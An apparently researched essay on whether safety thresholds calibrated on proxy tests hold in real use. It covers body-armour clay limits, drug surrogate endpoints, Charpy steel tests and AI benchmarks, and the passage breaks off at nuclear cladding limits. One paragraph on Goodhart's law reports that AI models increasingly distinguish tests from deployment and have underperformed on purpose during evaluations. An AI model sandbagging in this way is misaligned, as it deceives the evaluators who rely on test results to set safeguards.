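# Do safety thresholds set on proxy tests hold in real operation?

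## What a proxy test is and what it means for a threshold to transfer

A proxy test is a test on a substitute material, subject, task or environment, used when people cannot test the real harm directly. Body-armour testers shoot at a vest with clay behind it and reject the vest if the dent in the clay is deeper than 44 mm. AI developers give a new model sets of problems before they decide how tightly to guard it. Both decisions depend on a threshold (also called a limit or cut-off), which is the test value at which a decision changes, such as from pass to fail or from release to hold.

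Anyone who relies on a safety threshold set on a proxy test assumes that a number from the laboratory will separate safe from unsafe in the operational setting, meaning the actual conditions, users and environment of use. The assumption sometimes holds. Engineers, doctors and regulators have learned how to check it, mostly from cases where it failed.

### Why limits rest on substitutes

The most common obstacle to a direct test is that the failures in question are rare. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite an American aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Cars pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND report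 *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Even on aggressive assumptions, the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

Other harms are common enough to measure but take too long to appear during a test. EUPATI's *surrogate endpoint*, a glossary entry for patients, gives the example of blood pressure. Researchers measure it in drug trials because it is a risk factor for heart attacks and strokes, which could take very long to appear. Some direct tests are too dangerous, such as shooting at volunteers to find out whether a vest works. The danger is less obvious with AI, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that testing a model for certain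 dangerous abilities might mean prompting it to carry out tasks involved in weapons development. Cost also limits direct testing, because many safety tests destroy the item and a manufacturer can afford only a few of them.

### From harm to action

Every threshold on a proxy test depends on a chain of steps. Someone starts with a harm in real operation, finds a measurable response that goes with it, and then finds a way to produce the same response in a substitute. They set a cut-off for the readings, and the action taken depends on which side of it a reading falls.

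Suppose a factory makes oven gloves. The harm is a burnt hand, and the measurable response is the temperature the skin reaches. The substitute is a silicone hand with a thermometer in its palm. A technician pulls a glove over it, presses it against a metal block at 200 °C for 20 seconds and reads the thermometer. If the reading is above 43 °C, the factory does not sell that design.

Each link can fail independently. Most cooks may burn themselves with steam at the wrist, in which case palm temperature has little to do with the harm. Silicone may warm more slowly than skin, so the dummy can give a safe reading when a person would already feel pain. The engineers may have taken 43 °C from an older product without checking it against any burns. Or only the last link may fail, because the technician repeats a failed test until one reading comes in under the limit, or because a shop sells the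 gloves to a foundry.

In medicine, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by a joint working group of the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, distinguishes two kinds of validation. Analytical validation establishes that an instrument measures accurately. Clinical validation establishes that the measurement acceptably identifies or predicts the thing of interest. The factory's thermometer could pass analytical validation, with readings accurate to a hundredth of a degree, and those readings could still be useless for predicting what happens with steam.

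### Ranking, level and cut-off

Calibrating a threshold means choosing it by relating test readings to some measure of harm. Suppose the factory has burn records for five glove designs from a training kitchen, where cooks keep their gloves dry, and it accepts at most 50 burns per 100,000 uses. It then sells the gloves to restaurants, where they are usually damp and so conduct heat better, and to home bakers, who handle cooler trays.

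| Design | Test reading | Burns per 100,000 uses: training kitchen | Restaurants | Home bakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 °C | 12 | 48 | 3 |
| B | 39 °C | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| C | 42 °C | 40 | 160 | 10 |
| D | 45 °C | 80 | 320 | 20 |
| E | 48 °C | 160 | 640 | 40 |

In the training kitchen, the 43 °C limit classifies all five designs correctly. A, B and C pass and are acceptable, while D and E fail and are unacceptable. In the restaurants, the test still ranks the five designs correctly, but only A is acceptable. B and C also pass, although they cause 80 and 160 burns.

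A threshold transfers if it separates acceptable from unacceptable risk in operation about as well as it did in calibration. The 43 °C limit does not transfer to restaurants, even though the thermometer works and the designs still rank in the same order. People often confuse three questions: whether the test ranks items correctly, whether it predicts the right absolute level of harm, and whether the cut-off is in the right place.

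The distinction matters because the failures need different repairs. In the restaurants, the level is wrong by a constant factor of four. A systematic difference like this between what a proxy test predicts and what happens in operation is called a bias. A factory that knows its bias can correct for it, in this case by lowering the limit to about 37 °C. If the ranking had failed, changing the limit would not help. For example, if design A were made of a cloth that soaks up water, it might have the lowest reading on the dry dummy but burn the most hands in a wet kitchen. No cut-off on that test would then separate good gloves from bad ones, so the factory would need a different test.

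A limit can also lead to the right decision when the test's levels are quite inaccurate. If the test overstated the burns from design E by half, correcting the error would not change the decision, because E would still be far over the limit. Accuracy matters most near the limit. Even a test with perfect ranking and perfect levels does not determine where the limit should be, since somebody still has to decide that 50 burns are tolerable and 51 are not.

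Medical statisticians have studied the gap between ranking and level more closely than most, because doctors use risk models to decide whom to treat. They call correct ranking "discrimination" and a correct level "calibration". *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* explains that a model has the level right if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk go on to have the event. A model can easily rank patients correctly and still get the level wrong. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives an example in which a model predicts risks of 7% and 1% for two patients whose observed risks are 70% and 10%. The order is right, but a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would treat neither patient, even though the first needs treatment.

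This happens with real models too. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which other researchers had checked against the records of 2 million patients. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, which is how often a model gives a higher risk to a patient who later has the event than to one who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. QRISK2-2011 scored 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, which is practically a tie. But at the customary treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. QRISK2-2011's risk estimates were about right, whereas fewer than 20% of the men to whom NICE Framingham gave a 20% risk actually had an event. Judged by AUC alone, NICE Framingham would look slightly better, even though it would send nearly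 twice as many men for treatment.

Ranking may even improve in a new setting while the predicted level of risk becomes inaccurate. *BACT-URIE*, a score for the risk of heart infection in patients with a particular bacterium in the blood, had an AUC of 0.78 in the patients used to develop it and 0.91 in a new group, where it overestimated risk on average. The improvement may be due to chance, since the uncertainty range for the second AUC is 0.75 to 0.97, but the overestimate is harder to attribute to chance.

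### Unsafe and over-cautious errors

A misplaced threshold can be too lenient or too strict. In the restaurants, the glove limit passes designs that burn too many people. For the home bakers it is too strict, because the factory rejects designs D and E even though all five designs are acceptable there.

Too much caution usually has drawbacks. If the only gloves on sale are thick and clumsy, some bakers will pick up the tray with a tea towel. In medicine, Van Calster and colleagues note that a model that overestimates risk leads to overtreatment, and one that underestimates it leads to undertreatment. Governments face the same trade-off in AI policy, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

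Engineers usually set the threshold on the safe side of the estimated point of harm, leaving a distance between them, called a margin, to allow for error and ignorance. A margin reduces unsafe errors but increases over-cautious ones, and reducing both at once requires a better test.

### The terms used in AI testing

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as questions, into outputs, such as answers. Today's models have usually learned from data. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window and a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The public uses the system, so a tester who examines only the model, as testers often do, is already using the model as a proxy for the system.

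A benchmark is a fixed, standardised set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight, using tools and taking actions such as creating files or browsing the web. Because an agent can do damage during a test, testers often run it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts its effect on the outside world, perhaps by cutting off internet access. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for a bounded and instrumented experiment on a proxy of the deployed system. In both senses, the sandbox differs from the setting where the agent will operate.

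A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of very capable AI models says what it will do if a test shows a given level of danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying on these for now, because developers can evaluate ability more easily than they can estimate risk.

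Rare failures are as hard to measure with benchmarks as with test drives. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a clean result would show on a set of 520 harmful requests, the size of a public benchmark called AdvBench. If one model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests and another once in 2,000, the worse model would get through all 520 without a harmful answer about 59% of the time and the better one about 77% of the time. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that a model is the safer one. If the rates were one in 100 and one in 200, a clean result would be nearly 14 times as likely from the better model, which is strong evidence. The number of requests needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate of harm. If the safer model gives harmful answers half as often as the other, a clean result doubles the odds in its favour after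 about 140 requests when the worse model's rate is one in 100, but only after about 140,000 when that rate is one in 100,000. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, which may not be true of the items in a benchmark.

Adding more requests would fix that problem, but it would not make them resemble real ones. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. That proportion describes results on the test set. A model that fails on 3% of deliberately hostile requests may fail far less often with ordinary users, or more often with determined attackers. Its failure rate in real use is unknown until someone measures how common each kind of request is.

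*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) similarly divides doubts about an agent's score into those about internal validity (whether the score reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure) and those about external validity (whether that ability carries over to the intended use). Whether a threshold transfers depends on both kinds of validity.

### Four sources of mismatch

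When a threshold fails to transfer, it is often because the test reading is only weakly linked to the harm. Medical regulators grade the strength of this link. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls a substitute outcome "validated" if a clear mechanism and strong clinical data connect it with the benefit to patients, "reasonably likely" if the rationale is strong but the clinical data are insufficient, and a "candidate" while researchers are still evaluating it. AI testing has no settled equivalent, and it tends to have more steps between the reading and the harm. Yu and colleagues describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which designers first turn an idea such as safety into a set of prompts and then turn the model's answers into a number. They note that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the scale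 relates to harm.

Even a strong link may hold only for the cases in which it was studied. The calibration range is the set of materials, conditions and systems covered by the data behind a threshold. Using the threshold outside that range is another source of mismatch. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) gives the example of a model developed in a specialist hospital, whose risk estimates may be invalid for patients at a regional hospital or even at a specialist hospital abroad. The glove factory would leave its calibration range if it switched from cotton to a new fibre.

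A test may also leave out conditions of use. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot arm that passes a large suite of simulated trials and then makes unsafe contact in reality, because the simulator gave it an idealised gripper and a clock without jitter. Of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68% rely on isolated single exchanges with a model, although people hold long conversations with it. This problem overlaps with leaving the calibration range, and a damp glove is arguably a case of both. A factory can tell that it has left the range by comparing today's products and customers with those in its old records. To find a missing condition, it can watch cooks at work and list what the silicone hand never undergoes.

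Adaptation to the test is a different kind of mismatch because the test or the threshold itself causes it. Once a sale depends on a reading of 43 °C, designers have a reason to thicken the palm, where the thermometer sits, and use less cloth at the wrist. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In most fields the maker or the user adapts to the test, but an AI model may also do so itself. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability during evaluations. This kind of mismatch can appear after careful calibration and grow for as long as the threshold stays in force.

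## Tracing the link from test reading to injury: the body armour limit

A bullet stopped by body armour can still injure the wearer, because the back of the armour bulges inwards and strikes the chest. This injury, known as behind-armour blunt trauma, can range from a bruise to broken ribs or a torn liver. The 44 mm limit on the dent in clay is meant to keep such blows survivable. It dates from the 1970s, and enough of the original work is on record to examine each step linking the depth of the dent to injury in the wearer.

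### Where the 44 mm came from

According to the US National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012), the work began in 1973, when a branch of the Department of Justice asked an Army laboratory for light, inconspicuous armour for public officials. The programme soon included police officers. Bullets of .38 calibre or smaller made up 80% of the civilian handgun threat, so the researchers worked mainly with a .38 bullet at 244 m/s and a .22 bullet at 305 m/s. The armour had to stop the bullet and keep the risk of death from the blow below 10%, and the wearer had to be able to walk away. The researchers assumed medical help would arrive within an hour.

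The researchers used anaesthetised goats of 40 to 50 kg in place of a 70 kg man. To check the substitution, they directed a jet of water at organs from both species. Lungs and spleens responded similarly, but the goat's liver and kidneys were less resistant than a human's, so they regarded the goat as a conservative model.

They then put seven layers of Kevlar on the goats and shot them with the .38 bullet, aiming at different organs. They also fired the same bullet at the same armour mounted on a block of gelatin. Gelatin springs back after a blow, so they had to film it at high speed to see how deep the bulge went. The bulge averaged 44 mm deep. None of the goats died from the blow behind the armour, and the researchers took 44 mm as their reference value. At that point the figure represented a blow that goats had survived, and the tests did not show how much deeper the bulge would have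 to be to kill.

In other experiments, researchers struck unarmoured goats with blunt projectiles and fitted a logistic regression, a curve that estimates the probability of death from the depth of the blow. At 44 mm the estimate was about 10%, the highest risk the programme would accept. No goat had died at a depth of 44 mm or less, so the 10% comes from the fitted curve rather than from deaths observed at that depth.

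The 44 mm depth on film was measured in gelatin and the one on the curve in a goat, so the matching figures do not mean that the two results confirm each other.

The researchers turned to clay last, for practical reasons. The Justice Department's branch wanted police agencies to be able to run the test themselves, without high-speed cameras, so it asked for a backing material that was cheap, reusable, easy to handle and able to keep a dent. The researchers struck candidate materials with a 200 g hemispherical impactor at 55 m/s and compared them with goat chests that had received the same blow. None of the materials behaved like a chest. They chose Roma Plastilina No. 1, an oil-based modelling clay, because it deformed about as deeply as gelatin and kept the dent. Prather, Swann and Hawkins published the method in 1977, and testers have used the 44 mm limit in clay ever since.

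### Which way the limit errs

The National Research Council calculated that the same impactor went about 1.28 times as deep into clay as into a goat's chest, and that this ratio hardly changed for goat deformations between 30 and 60 mm. Multiplying a depth in the goat by 1.28 therefore converts it to a depth in clay.

| | Depth in goat chest | Depth in clay |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% risk of death on the impactor curve | 44 mm | 56 mm |
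| The limit as testers apply it | 34 mm | 44 mm |

On these figures, the limit is conservative. Armour that leaves a 44 mm dent in clay would push in a goat's chest by only 34 mm, 10 mm less than the depth at which the risk of death is 10%. A limit set exactly at that risk would be 56 mm in clay. The 10 mm difference arose because the researchers carried the number 44 from one material to another without converting it, not because they added a safety margin.

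The limit's caution depends on the ratio, which comes from one hard impactor at one speed. In *A Novel Paradigm to Develop Regional Thoracoabdominal Criteria* (2023), Yoganandan, Shah and colleagues reanalysed the original data and concluded that clay and gelatin were stiffer than the goat. If so, a blow dents clay less than a chest, and 44 mm in clay corresponds to more than 44 mm in the body. The limit would then err towards danger. The two analyses may apply to different impacts, since Yoganandan and colleagues looked at a range of projectiles and speeds. Even so, it is uncertain whether the limit errs towards caution or danger, which is a more serious problem than the size of the error.

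In the same reanalysis, Yoganandan and colleagues used 74 tests on goat chests to estimate that a depth of 44.7 mm carries a 10% risk of death, almost exactly the original figure. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 17.6 to 55.4 mm, or 23 to 71 mm in clay at the 1.28 ratio. The goat data therefore do little to settle where the limit should be, since 30 mm and 65 mm both fall within this range, as does the current limit.

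Prather and his colleagues associated depths above 50 mm with a death rate of about 15%, but warned that the data were too limited for solid conclusions. The National Research Council called the correlation with injury "quite limited", even for the soft armour it came from. One reason is that the curve relating depth to death comes from tests of blunt projectiles on animals without armour. The original researchers also stressed that more tests were needed to refine the 44 mm limit, but according to Yoganandan and colleagues, nobody carried them out.

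Op ‘t Eynde, Pang and colleagues explain in *The Fundamental Limitations of Clay for Assessing Human Response* that the clay has also become stiffer as the manufacturer's recipe has drifted, so laboratories now heat it to about 38 °C, whereas the original researchers used it at about 20 °C. Before a test, technicians drop a spherical weight on the clay from a height of 2 m and accept the block if the dents are 17 to 21 mm deep. This check keeps the blocks similar to each other, but it does not establish that warm modern clay has the same relationship to a human chest as the 1977 clay did.

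### From handguns to rifles

In the late 1970s, criminals began to use more powerful handguns, and researchers tested .357 and 9 mm bullets against 16 layers of Kevlar. The bullets produced a bulge similar to that in the original tests. A few goat experiments produced similar injuries and no deaths, but the programme ended before the researchers could confirm the result. The limit was therefore extended to more powerful handguns with only a little evidence to support it.

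The 44 mm limit was extended to rifle bullets with almost no medical evidence. Soldiers, and increasingly police officers, wear hard plates to stop these bullets, and testers judge the plates by the same limit. A typical 7.62 mm rifle bullet leaves the muzzle with 3.4 kJ of energy, nearly seven times as much as a 9 mm handgun bullet. Soft armour catches a bullet by stretching, whereas a hard plate breaks or splits into layers as it absorbs the energy, and its back surface moves much faster. The Prather study included no comprehensive work on rifle bullets hitting hard plates. In its table of the method's strengths and weaknesses, the Research Council credits the method with "limited medical validation" for soft armour and none for hard armour.

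Bass, Salzar and colleagues (2006), in *Injury Risk in Behind Armor Blunt Thoracic Trauma*, tried to supply some. They fitted polyethylene plates to nine human cadavers and fired a 7.62 mm bullet at each breastbone, at speeds from 668 to 791 m/s. They chose a plate that would bulge a great deal without letting the bullet through. A commercial laboratory fired 20 more shots at the same kind of plate over clay, in roughly the same range of speeds. The depth of the dent in the clay was only weakly related to the bullet's speed. The dent's area and volume were more closely related to speed, but speed still accounted for less than 60% of their variation. Injuries in the cadavers ranged from grazed skin to severe fractures of the breastbone. Bass and colleagues report that the injuries were generally worse at higher speeds and in cadavers with less dense bone.

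The Research Council repeated this contrast between clay and cadavers as grounds for concern about rifle plates. The data support the claim that clay depth barely changed with speed, over a range in which some bodies had trivial injuries and others serious ones. The evidence that injury rose with speed is weaker. On a scale of threat to life that runs up to 6, the two fastest bullets caused injuries of grades 1 and 2, while the two grade 4 injuries came at 762 and 698 m/s. Across the nine cadavers, the correlation between speed and grade is only about 0.04. Differences in bone strength could be hiding a real effect of speed, but nine bodies are too few to show it. A block of clay also cannot reproduce the differences between people's bones.

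The limit is the same for all parts of the body, although nobody derived it from blows to the spine. Bass and colleagues turned over one of the cadavers and fired at the plate over its spine, at about the speed they had used on its breastbone. The injury was grade 5 instead of grade 4, though one pair of shots proves little.

### The record in the field

Police officers and soldiers have worn armour that meets the limit for decades and have seldom been seriously injured behind it. The Research Council lists "apparent success in field" among the method's strengths for both soft and hard armour. Bass and colleagues criticise clay, but say that the standard has arguably led to designs that saved thousands of lives.

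*Is behind armour blunt trauma a real threat*, by Carr, Horsfall and Malbon, is the most systematic search for contrary evidence. It reviewed 50 sources and found no death from blunt trauma in anyone whose armour had been designed for the bullet that hit it. It did find two deaths where the armour had not been designed for the bullet. A soldier in Vietnam died after an M-16 bullet hit a vest that was probably nylon and not meant to stop rifles. A police officer wearing armour rated for a handgun died after being shot with a powerful rifle; the armour seems to have bulged about 100 mm into his body. The survivors included two officers from the first field trials of seven-layer Kevlar, who were both hit by .38 bullets at close range and then chased their attackers.

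This is good evidence that armour built to the limit rarely kills its wearer, at least for soft armour and handguns, but poor evidence of where the limit should be. Carr and colleagues point out that the absence of deaths may result from the limit itself, because a vest often needs more layers to keep the dent under 44 mm than to stop a handgun bullet. Nobody has a comparable record for vests that dent clay by 55 mm. Carr and colleagues also note that governments may hold unpublished reports.

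There is little injury data for hard plates. The best collection that Bass and colleagues knew of covered 17 Soviet soldiers in Afghanistan, who wore several designs of armour. Most had heavy bruising, and two had ruptured or abscessed lungs. If none of 17 people dies, the true risk of death could still be as high as 16% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is above the 10% that the 1970s programme was prepared to accept. This calculation also assumes that the 17 are a random sample, but a collection of this kind may well leave out some of the dead.

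Animal tests are less reassuring. Op 't Eynde and colleagues cite an experiment on 22 pigs behind ceramic plates and soft backing, in which half the animals died at a deformation depth of 40 mm and a quarter at 34 mm, both below the 44 mm limit. Pigs have differently shaped chests, so these rates do not apply directly to people, but they make it hard to treat the limit as safe for rifle fire.

A difference in fit may explain part of the gap between the laboratory and the field. In the standard test the armour lies flat against the clay, while on a person there is often space behind the plate. Iwaskiw, Ott and colleagues, in *The Effects of Armour Fit and Body Habitus*, put air gaps and human flesh between a rifle plate and the clay, and found that each millimetre of either reduced the dent by about 1 mm. A plate that would leave a 44 mm dent when flat against the clay would leave one of about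 32 mm with a 12 mm gap behind it. If most wearers have such a gap, the test represents a worst case. A thin soldier with a tightly strapped plate gets less of this protection.

### What newer tests have added

To compare clay with living tissue, Op 't Eynde and colleagues used an indenter, a plastic projectile shaped like the bulge that forms behind a struck rifle plate, which can deliver the same blow to different targets. They fired it into clay 52 times and compared the results with earlier shots at live pigs. Reaching a similar depth took over 30% more energy in clay than in the pigs, which fits Yoganandan and colleagues' conclusion that clay is stiffer than a chest. Some blows that dented the clay by less than 44 mm gave the pigs injuries that would have needed immediate medical attention in the field.

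They also found that clay does not hold its shape as well as the researchers of the 1970s had hoped. It sprang back by 5% to 25% after each blow, so a dent that measures 44 mm afterwards may have been about 46 to 55 mm at its deepest. The rebound varied from shot to shot and did not depend on the energy of the blow or the depth of the dent, so testers could not correct for it as they could for a constant rebound.

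The largest and most recent set of human data comes from a conference presentation by Iwaskiw, Hahne and colleagues (2026), *Lightweight Armor-Induced Thoracic Behind Armor Blunt Trauma*. It summarises 69 tests on cadavers behind polyethylene plates and 241 shots at matching armour on clay and other targets. Military pathologists and surgeons judged whether each injury would have kept a soldier from duty or might have killed. For blows to the breastbone and the side of the chest, the researchers could then plot the risk of a potentially fatal injury directly against the depth of the dent in clay.

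That risk was low at around 44 mm. Beyond 46 mm it was higher at the side than at the breastbone. In the lower abdomen every injury was survivable, even at the deepest dents the plate could produce, but shots over the spine began to break the bodies of vertebrae at about 45 mm. These results are the closest yet to a direct check of the limit for rifle fire, and they suggest that 44 mm is roughly right for this plate and bullet. They do not correct the flaws in the original derivation or cover other plates or bullets. Because the tests used cadavers, they also could not show bleeding, swelling or shock. Iwaskiw and colleagues report that their work led to the acceptance of armour 67% lighter than the plate previously in use, which gives an idea of how much weight poor knowledge of injury can add to armour.

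The US Army is looking for a better basis for the limit. Army Times reports that the Army has signed contracts worth $8 million for experiments with indenters on pigs and live fire on armoured cadavers. In one of the pig experiments, three of seven animals suffered non-fatal liver lacerations. The researchers want to learn whether energy, impulse, momentum, deformation or another quantity best predicts injury.

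The current US standard for police armour, the National Institute of Justice's *Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor* (2023), still sets the limit at 44.0 mm for both soft vests and hard plates. A single dent may be as deep as 50.0 mm if the average for that model and bullet, plus an allowance for the spread of the results, stays within 44.0 mm. The institute has begun listing armour that meets this standard, and it expects to keep the list for the previous standard until at least the end of 2029 (*Find compliant armor*).

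The statistical allowance makes the verdict on a vest more reliable, because the verdict depends less on one lucky or unlucky shot. DOT&E's *Standardization of Hard Body Armor Testing* (2010), from the Pentagon's testing office, had a similar aim and adopted a protocol to give high confidence in results for penetration and dent depth. But high confidence that a plate dents clay by less than 44 mm does not show how well that limit predicts injury. In the medical terms introduced earlier, it improves analytical validation but not clinical validation.

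### Why correlation with harm is not enough

Even if the depth of the dent in the clay had correlated closely with injury in every test so far, designers could still go wrong by relying on it, because changing the armour to make the dent smaller may affect the wearer in other ways. Many patients died before doctors recognised the same problem in medicine.

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing they would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. The investigators first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned those who had responded to continue on a drug or take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported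 the results in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The extra beats were a genuine warning sign, and the drugs suppressed them. But the beats were largely a symptom of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs also seem to have caused fatal arrhythmias in some patients. Arrhythmia killed 43 people on the drugs, compared with 16 on placebo. A doctor who judged the treatment only by the surrogate endpoint, the count of extra beats, would have thought it was working even though the patients' risk of death had more than doubled.

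Clay depth could mislead a designer in a similar way. Bass and colleagues describe earlier experiments that recorded two peaks of pressure in the body behind armour, a very sharp one when the back of the armour meets the chest and a slower one as the chest wall moves inwards. By one analysis, the sharp peak carries about ten times as much energy as the slow one. Clay depth measures only how far the surface has moved by the end of the impact. According to the National Research Council, researchers have not settled how much the sharp peak contributes to injury. If it contributes a lot, a stiffer plate could leave a shallower dent in the clay but injure the wearer more.

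The limit also treats a broad bulge and a narrow one alike if they are equally deep. Some light, flexible vests bulge in a narrow spike, which experts call pencilling, and the spike can break the skin and push into the flesh. Carr and colleagues describe officers with wounds 15 and 38 mm deep behind vests that the bullet had not perforated.

### Questions for an assessor

The armour case and the CAST trial suggest what to ask about any limit that rests on a substitute:

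- What harm is the limit meant to prevent, in whom, and how much of it is acceptable? The 1970s programme accepted up to a 10% risk of death, with a doctor less than an hour away. A soldier who has to wait six hours for a surgeon faces a different risk from the same dent.
- What did people actually measure at each link? If a number passes from one material to another, somebody should be able to show the conversion and say which impacts it covers.
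- Where do the data on injury come from? Cadavers have human anatomy but no living processes. Animals have living processes but different anatomy, and experimenters may follow them for only a couple of hours, too short a time for some lung failure to develop. Field records concern the right people, but often lack the details of what hit them, and they can only describe armour already in use. The Research Council advises combining as many of the three as possible.
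- Did anyone observe harm near the cut-off, or does the risk there come from a fitted curve? How wide is the uncertainty at that point?
- Which details of the substitute have changed since the calibration, including its recipe, its temperature and the way technicians handle it?
- If a designer finds a new way to improve the reading, will the harm fall with it? A correlation across existing products cannot answer this. It takes an experiment in which somebody changes the product, records the reading and then measures the harm separately, as the CAST investigators did when they counted deaths.

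## Checking whether use has moved outside the range the limit was calibrated on

A limit is based on data from particular products in particular conditions. Manufacturers then change the products and customers find new uses for them, but the limit usually stays the same. This is how testers came to apply the 44 mm clay limit to rifle rounds on hard plates. Before relying on an old limit, an assessor has to check whether the current case is still within the calibration range. This can be difficult because nobody may have thought to record the change that matters.

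### Ship steel

Steel that bends when warm may snap when cold, and the Charpy impact test measures this change. A technician cuts a shallow V-shaped notch in one side of a steel bar 10 mm square, brings the bar to a chosen temperature and breaks it with a swinging pendulum. The more energy the bar absorbs as it breaks, the lower the pendulum swings afterwards. Repeating the test at several temperatures gives a curve of absorbed energy against temperature, which for many steels rises steeply as the metal changes from brittle to tough.

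During the Second World War, American shipyards welded cargo ships quickly, and some of the hulls cracked or broke in two. Investigators cut Charpy bars from the damaged plates and compared plates where cracks had started with plates where they had stopped. *Significance of Charpy-V Test Parameters as Criteria for Quenched and Tempered Steels* (Puzak and Lange, 1972) reports that a statistical analysis indicated that an absorbed energy of 15 foot-pounds (about 20 joules) protected against catastrophic fractures starting from small flaws. Few proxy tests are linked so directly to harm, since the plates had failed in real ships.

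Earlier studies at the US Naval Research Laboratory, where Puzak and Lange worked, had shown that each type of low-strength steel needed its own energy value, so standards bodies published a table of values. That solution did not extend to quenched and tempered steels, which manufacturers heat, cool quickly and reheat to make them stronger. Designers put a stronger steel under more stress, so it has to absorb more energy to give the same protection against a crack. A fixed figure of 15 foot-pounds therefore gives less protection as strength increases.

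Some engineers hoped to avoid the problem by measuring how much the bar widens as it breaks, known as its lateral expansion. They believed that a fixed expansion would require more energy from a stronger steel. The American code for pressure vessels already required an expansion of 15 thousandths of an inch (0.38 mm) for several steels. Puzak and Lange tested the idea on data from more than 800 specimens of about 50 quenched and tempered steels, the strongest nearly three times as strong as the weakest. Expansion rose in proportion to energy regardless of the steel's strength, so requiring a fixed expansion was nearly the same as requiring a fixed energy.

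A one-inch plate of HY-130, a high-strength steel, gave different results in the Charpy test and the dynamic tear test, which breaks a much larger specimen of the plate's full thickness. In the tear test, the plate was brittle at −73 °C, where it absorbed 500 foot-pounds, and tough at −18 °C, where it absorbed 4,300. The Charpy readings rose only gradually over the same range, and the Charpy bars reached the expansion required by the criterion at about −96 °C. The criterion would therefore have approved the plate for use at about −96 °C, even though the full-thickness specimen was still brittle at −73 °C.

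This comparison is between two laboratory tests, and Puzak and Lange had written the laboratory's standard method for the tear test. The evidence from two compressed-air flasks is stronger because engineers raised the air pressure in them until they burst. Both flasks were made of the same type of quenched and tempered steel, and each had a sharp slit, two feet long, cut about three-quarters of the way through its one-inch wall.

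| | Flask E-71 | Flask E-75 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at which Charpy bars reached the required expansion | below −73 °C | below −112 °C |
| Nil-ductility temperature | −18 °C | −57 °C |
| Approximate temperature of the burst test | 10 °C | 13 °C |
| Result | broke into large pieces | split open in one piece |

By the Charpy criterion, both flasks had a margin of more than 80 °C, but E-71 still broke into pieces. A different test, in which a weight is dropped on a steel plate with a small crack in it, gives the nil-ductility temperature, below which the plate breaks without first bending. E-71 burst 28 °C above that temperature and E-75 burst 69 °C above it. An existing chart based on the nil-ductility temperature correctly predicted that E-71 would fragment and E-75 would tear. Two flasks are a small sample, but the Charpy criterion gave no indication that they would fail differently.

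A table of values could correct the bias in Charpy results for the low-strength steels. Puzak and Lange traced the more fundamental problem with the quenched and tempered steels to the Charpy bar itself, which is too small, and its notch too shallow and blunt, to reproduce the stresses around a crack in a thick plate. Engineers could still work out a separate correlation for each grade of steel, but Puzak and Lange thought using a better test was more practical.

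Since the early 1980s, shipbuilders have increasingly used a newer kind of steel that is strengthened by controlling its temperature during rolling and cooling. They have used it under the design criteria written for conventional steel. The Ship Structure Committee's *Optimized Design Parameters for Welded TMCP Steels* (1997) found that a widely used correlation between toughness tests erred on the unsafe side for this material. But according to the report, the steel's toughness is excellent and should easily meet the requirements for ships at 0 °C. A product outside the calibration range may therefore be safe, but the old correlation is no longer evidence of its safety.

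### Nuclear fuel tubes

In most power reactors, the uranium fuel sits in tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. If a large cooling pipe breaks, the tubes overheat in steam. The steam oxidises the metal, and oxygen that soaks into the wall makes it brittle. Emergency water then cools the tubes abruptly, which can shatter them. The fragments may prevent water from reaching the fuel, which could melt.

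Regulators cannot stage a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) in a working power station, so the US rule requires operators to calculate what would happen and show that no fuel tube would exceed 1204 °C (2200 °F) or oxidise through more than 17% of its wall. Both limits date from a public hearing in 1973. Hache and Chung's *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* reviews the records of that hearing.

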